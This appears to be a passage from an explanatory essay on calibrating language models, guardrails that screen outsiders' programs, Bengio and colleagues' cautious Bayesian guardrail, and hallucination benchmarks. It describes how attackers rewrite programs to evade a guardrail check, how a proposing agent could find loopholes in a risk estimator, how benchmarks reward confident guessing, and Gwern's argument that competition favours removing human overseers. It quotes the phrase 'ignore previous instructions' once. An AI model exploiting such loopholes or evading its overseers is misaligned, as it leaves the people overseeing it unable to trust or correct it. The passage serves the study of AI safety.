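#### Accuracy and calibration in practice

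Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an error of 0.03. On maths problems, accuracy was 72.9% without the term and 72.7% with it, and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

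The improvement was mostly in calibration. On the paragraph questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% would score 0.24, so the trained model was only slightly better than a constant at telling which of its answers were right. Extra computation helped a little. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the part of its reasoning that assessed its uncertainty, the length fell from 249 tokens to 113 and the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write such an assessment lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the effect came from the reward.

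On subjects outside the training data, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers in different attempts at the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%, so anyone betting against it at those odds could guarantee a profit.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. Their reward penalizes a gap between the two numbers when the answer is correct, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths and tested it on maths and on other subjects:

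| Training reward | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee's reward | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

With the extra terms, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If they carried the same weight as the Brier term, a model that is right 70% of the time would do best by stating 58% confidence. With a tenth of that weight, the best stated confidence would be 69%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so some of the improvement in the last column may come from a general push towards lower confidence.

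Training on single right or wrong outcomes is noisy, because nobody observes a model's true chance of success on a question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) estimates that chance by having the model answer each question several times. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that confidence trained separately from the answer, with a strictly proper scoring rule, matches on average the model's success rate on that question. But a model that solves a problem in six of eight attempts could satisfy this by stating 75% every time, including on the two failures. To do better, it has to check the answer it has just written, which again takes computation.

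The Brier term also changes which computations are worthwhile. Since the expected reward is p², reasoning that raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, and reasoning that raises it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone increases by 0.10 in either case. If the extra reasoning carried a penalty of 0.05, a model trained on correctness alone would reason further on both questions, while one trained with the Brier term would hedge on the first and reason further only on the second.

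## What spread-out answers cost the people who rely on them

A model that hedges instead of reasoning further saves computation, but the person who asked the question still has to decide what to do. Calibration gives that person two guarantees, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls "no surprises" and "no regrets".

In the city where it rains on 30% of days, a stallholder earns $100 by setting up on a dry day, loses $100 on a wet one, and earns nothing by staying at home. Setting up makes sense whenever the chance of rain is below 50%. If the forecaster announces 30% every morning, the stallholder can expect to earn 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $100, or $40 a day, and the actual average will match. This is the "no surprises" guarantee. The "no regrets" guarantee is that no other fixed way of reading the forecast would earn more, which follows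 from applying Foster and Vohra's result about relabelling to decisions. Someone who treated every 30% as 60%, for example, would stay at home and earn nothing. Both guarantees hold for every user and every set of costs, so the forecaster doesn't need to know who is using the forecast.

"No regrets" only compares rules that use the forecast and nothing else. A stallholder who also looks at the sky might do better, and so might one with a sharper forecaster. Suppose the sharper forecaster is also calibrated, and announces a 90% chance of rain on some days and 5% on the others. Since it rains on 30% of days, it must announce 5% on about 71% of them. The stallholder sets up only on those days and earns $90 on average each time, or $64 a day overall. Perfect forecasts would bring in $70. The flat 30% forecast therefore costs the stallholder $24 a day compared with the sharper one, even though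 both are calibrated.

If a wet day cost the stallholder only $5, they would set up every day whichever forecaster they used, so the sharper forecasts would be worth nothing. Those forecasts would still score better on log loss by the same amount, because log loss doesn't depend on how people use a forecast.

Real predictors are only roughly calibrated. Hu and Wu showed in 2024 that a user who trusts such a predictor loses at most a constant times its expected calibration error, provided the outcome can change the user's payoff by at most one unit. Building on this result, Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite number of past cases is enough to estimate the worst-case loss if users may reinterpret the forecasts in any way. Estimating it is feasible for rules that never reverse the order of two forecasts, such as moving a threshold, which is the adjustment a guardrail's operator is most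 likely to make.

### One harmful program in a thousand

Suppose a company wants to run a million programs written by outsiders, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Each program's code determines whether it is harmful, but the company's guardrail can't trace how each one runs in the time available, so it gives every program a 0.1% chance of being harmful. As in the earlier example with a 2% base rate, any threshold either passes everything or blocks everything. A threshold of 1% passes all 1,000 harmful programs, and a threshold of 0.05% blocks all 999,000 harmless ones.

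A check that takes little computation, flags 5% of programs and catches 80% of the harmful ones would flag 50,000 programs. Of these, 800 are harmful, so the right forecast for them is 1.6%. Of the other 950,000, 200 are harmful, so the right forecast is about 0.02%. Both thresholds now fall between these two forecasts.

Suppose each harmless program earns the company $1 when it runs. A threshold of 1% is right if a harmful program costs $99, and a threshold of 0.05% is right if it costs $1,999. The company's total earnings are:

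| What the guardrail has to go on | Harmful program costs $99 | Harmful program costs $1,999 |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate | $900,000 | $0 |
| The cheap check | $930,000 | $550,000 |
| The cheap check, once attackers evade it | $850,800 | −$1,049,200 |
| The right answer for every program | $999,000 | $999,000 |

At the higher cost, the quick check lets the company go from running no programs to earning more than half of the possible total. Yet it lowers the guardrail's log loss by less than 0.003 bits per program, and even a perfect answer would lower it by only 0.011 bits. Training on log loss over ordinary programs therefore gives little reward for a computation that is worth a lot to the company. A developer could correct for this by training more heavily on harmful programs, but would then need to adjust the forecasts back to the real base rate.

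The company could also spend more computation on individual programs. If tracing a program always settled whether it was harmful, tracing the flagged ones would recover 49,200 harmless programs and be worth up to 98 cents per program traced. Tracing an unflagged program is worth only 2 cents if a harmful one costs $99, but 42 cents if it costs $1,999. How much computation makes sense therefore depends on the stakes as well as on how uncertain the forecast is. In 2024, Bengio proposed something similar for the Scientist AI, which could keep sampling possibilities at run time on difficult cases, much as the Go program AlphaGo refines its initial estimate of a move by searching further.

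#### When attackers choose the questions

The figures for the quick check hold only if harmful programs keep looking the way they did when the developers measured it. Attackers can test their programs against the check and rewrite them until they pass. If they all succeed, the 1,000 harmful programs go unflagged, and about 0.105% of unflagged programs are harmful, five times the stated 0.021%. The guardrail still blocks 49,200 programs, all of them harmless.

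When each harmful program costs $1,999, a company relying on "no surprises" expects to earn $550,000 but loses more than $1 million. It would have done better with no check, because it would then have blocked every program. The forecasts are off by an average of only 0.16 percentage points, which would be too small to see on most calibration charts. But because the payoff can swing by $2,000, even that error can lose the company several dollars per program, while a harmless program earns only $1.

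The number could also rise above five if attackers write more harmful programs, and a guardrail that reliably passes such programs would give them a reason to. Tracing is much harder to exploit, because a completed trace gives the right answer no matter who wrote the program. A hedged answer depends on where the questions come from, as with the forecaster who gives 1.09% to a number from a program that generates encryption keys.

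### Acting on the most alarming theory

A more cautious guardrail could act on the most alarming theory that remains plausible instead of averaging over theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when this gives a guarantee and tried it in a small game.

The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then blocks an action if any kept theory gives a harm probability above the threshold. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the last predicts harm, with a 90% chance. Averaging puts the risk at 9%. With α at 0.2, the guardrail drops the last theory and puts the risk at zero. With α at 0.05, it keeps that theory and puts the risk at 90%.

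Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, and so never underestimates the risk. The proof assumes that the list of theories included the true one from the start.

An agent in the game has up to 25 turns and chooses one of ten levers on each. Each lever has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features are rewarded. A lever's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and random noise raises or lowers each reward. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding levers are therefore also the most dangerous, which Bengio and colleagues intended as a model of cases where profit conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start,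 and the agent updates their probabilities after each reward.

They ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails, over a range of thresholds:

- A guardrail that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 10%.
- One that averaged over the possible lists had no explosions at low thresholds. At higher ones it had many, and the agent generally earned less than with the guardrail that knew the list.
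- The cautious guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent.
- The cautious guardrail with α in between did about as well as averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward, sometimes the reverse.

A simpler cautious guardrail, which used only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, was about as restrictive as the guardrail with α near 0.

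Even the guardrail with full knowledge did badly at a 10% threshold because risks add up over an episode. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. At 1% per action, it is still 22%. An operator who can tolerate a 1% risk over the whole episode would need a threshold of about 0.04%.

The theorem is also hard to use in this game. Each list starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and any α above 0.001 guarantees nothing. Overall, the cautious guardrail overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires. But with a large α, its overestimates came mostly from safer actions, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

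The game contains no computational uncertainty, since a computer can update 1,024 probabilities exactly, and every payment gives the agent new evidence. The programs differ on both points. If "this program is harmful" is treated as a theory with a probability of 0.1%, a guardrail with α above 0.001 drops the theory and passes every program. With α below 0.001, it keeps the theory, which predicts harm with certainty, and blocks every program. Reading the forecast more cautiously therefore still leaves the guardrail either passing or blocking every program. It can treat programs differently only if a computation distinguishes some from others.

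Bengio and colleagues list the problems they haven't solved. They have no upper bound on how much a cautious guardrail might overestimate risk, and they ask how to correct for a neural network's errors in estimating it. They also ask how to make sure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Such an agent would be using the attackers' strategy from the program example against the guardrail that is supposed to control it.

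### Margins and abstention

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address concerns about approximate forecasts with safety margins and abstention. If the Predictor's probability is usually within some distance of the exact posterior, the guardrail can lower its threshold by that distance. With a threshold of 1% and a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, it would block anything above 0.9%.

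Allowing a small margin for error works well for questions like rain in Montreal, where the exact posterior may itself be 5% and the Predictor might return 6%. It works much less well when a program's code determines whether it is harmful, because the exact posterior is then 0 or 1. A guardrail that always gives a 0.1% chance of harm is off by 0.1 percentage points on harmless programs and by 99.9 on harmful ones. Its error is at most 0.1 points on 99.9% of programs, so a small margin looks justified. But the exceptions are the programs the guardrail exists to stop, and a margin wide enough to cover them would block every program.

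Abstention has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues recommend it in safety-critical settings when uncertainty is large, but a forecast of 0.1% has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so it doesn't look uncertain. They also describe using the Predictor as a classifier that returns "true" for probabilities near 1, "false" for those near 0 and "unknown" otherwise. If "near" means within 0.5 percentage points, and the Predictor gives every program a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the classifier returns "false" for the claim that a program is harmful every time, without having examined any of the programs. For rare harms, a guardrail would do better to decide whether to abstain based on which checks it has completed, as well as how far its forecast is from 0.

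The design's measure of risk also affects who loses out from hedging. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. Raising the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.1% increases the log-odds by 2.30, and raising it from 10% to 50% increases them by 2.20. A limit of 2.25 would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds far more to the chance of harm. The rule is strict about answers that make rare disasters more likely, which suits the harms the paper is about, but it could serve people badly in a situation that is already dangerous.

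Withholding must also be the safe option. If the program is an urgent repair to a hospital's computers, blocking it has its own risks, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Their safety theorem concerns coordinated errors, so it doesn't cover the failures in the program example. It excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes from missing data or computation, deliberate misuse, and adversarial queries. A harmful program that the low-compute check misses is an honest mistake, and one rewritten to evade the check is an adversarial query. These exclusions are reasonable in a theorem about hidden goals, but they mean that proving the Predictor honest would not show that a guardrail built on it protects anyone from a problem it lacks the computation to detect. Epistemic caution doesn't guarantee that protection either, because it still allows rare confident errors after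 finite training.

Bengio and colleagues expect their design to have some resistance to attacks that work by giving instructions, because it records a line such as "ignore previous instructions" as something somebody wrote, not as an order to follow. This defence doesn't apply to a program that conceals its damage, since such a program gives no instructions. As future work, they suggest a separate estimator of the guardrail's error that would adjust the guardrail's threshold.

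### Tests that reward a guess

In the cases so far, the user saw a probability, but a language model usually writes out one answer, and the reader can't see how widely its probability was spread. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

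"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces confident falsehoods partly to calibration itself. A model could avoid all errors by saying "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list of questions, but it would fit its training text poorly. The same argument applies to questions that take too much computation to answer, such as "What is the decryption of this message?" Suppose the training text gives the right decryption 30% of the time and "I don't know" the rest. A fast model that reproduces these proportions but can't tell a right decryption from a wrong one will give a wrong decryption nearly 30% of the time. Its hedging is calibrated to the training text as a whole, but almost every reader who gets a decryption gets a wrong one, stated with confidence.

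Sometimes a little more computation is enough to get the right answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing, spelled out the word letter by letter and reliably counted one D.

Further training could teach a model to admit when it hasn't worked something out, but most tests penalize this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, and may still rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer containing invented facts. When a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *On the Fundamental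 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how reward models trained on their judgements learn the same preference.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, so a model that is 70% sure would expect to score 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2 points, by answering, and should say "I don't know". To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the same kind of threshold the stallholder uses. Kalai and colleagues want to add these targets to established tests, including tests of software repair, because developers pay less attention to specialized hallucination tests.

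This change would treat hedged answers fairly, but it would also increase the reward for working out the answer, at least on questions the model has the means to solve. On a question where a model has an even chance of guessing right, computing the answer raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1 under ordinary marking, and from 0 to 1 with a 90% target.

"I don't know" also discards information. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident gives the same reply at 85% confidence as at 5%, though someone who needed only 60% confidence would act on the 85% answer. A calibrated number would serve people with either threshold, provided they read it and are willing to act on it.

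### Systems that choose what to compute

Many users want the job done more than they want a forecast. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses this point to answer Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. Gwern replies that people would rather be at their destination. In high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half of the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. Competition therefore favours removing the overseer, although regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow this down. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because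 users want it and it makes business sense.

Hedging can make this commercial pressure worse. A rival company that runs every program and leaves other people to pay for the damage would earn $999,000. A careful company with a 0.05% threshold and only the base rate would earn nothing, so it would probably abandon either the guardrail or the business. With the quick check, the careful company would still run 949,800 harmless programs and earn only about 5% less than the rival, so it could afford to keep the guardrail.

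Gwern also argues that agents make better predictors. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so with enough training it should match any pure predictor, and it will do better wherever choosing actions helps. These actions can include choosing which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and when to stop a trial, so they needn't affect the outside world. In the program example, suppose the company can trace only 50,000 programs. It will find about 50 of the harmful ones if it picks programs at random, but 800 if it uses the quick check to pick them.

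The argument that agents can always match predictors is about what is possible, and Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It doesn't show that the same network has to both predict and choose, or that the network's reward has to depend on events in the world. Much of a modern system's ability may come from prediction on fixed data, with a fairly small component deciding how to use the predictions.

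Bengio and colleagues use this gap in their July 2026 paper, proposing that explicit code that people can audit take any actions, while the Predictor only supplies probabilities. The code may search databases, run simulations or call other tools, as long as this reduces the error on the current query and the Predictor receives the results only as information to condition on. If a learned component chooses the tools, it should be judged on how much it improves prediction, not on its effects in the world. By this rule, a component that learned which programs to trace would be acceptable if its reward were the fall in log loss, but not if its reward were the company's profits.

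This is a good answer to the claim that only agents can choose their computations well. But a component trained to choose traces is still a learned search procedure, and as with the Explainer, people can inspect which traces it requests more easily than why it requests them. The answer is weaker against the economic argument, because auditing takes time and the design rules out a system that learns from the results of its own actions, which some customers may want. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of full agents to later work, and warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure to steer events that their approach is meant to exclude.
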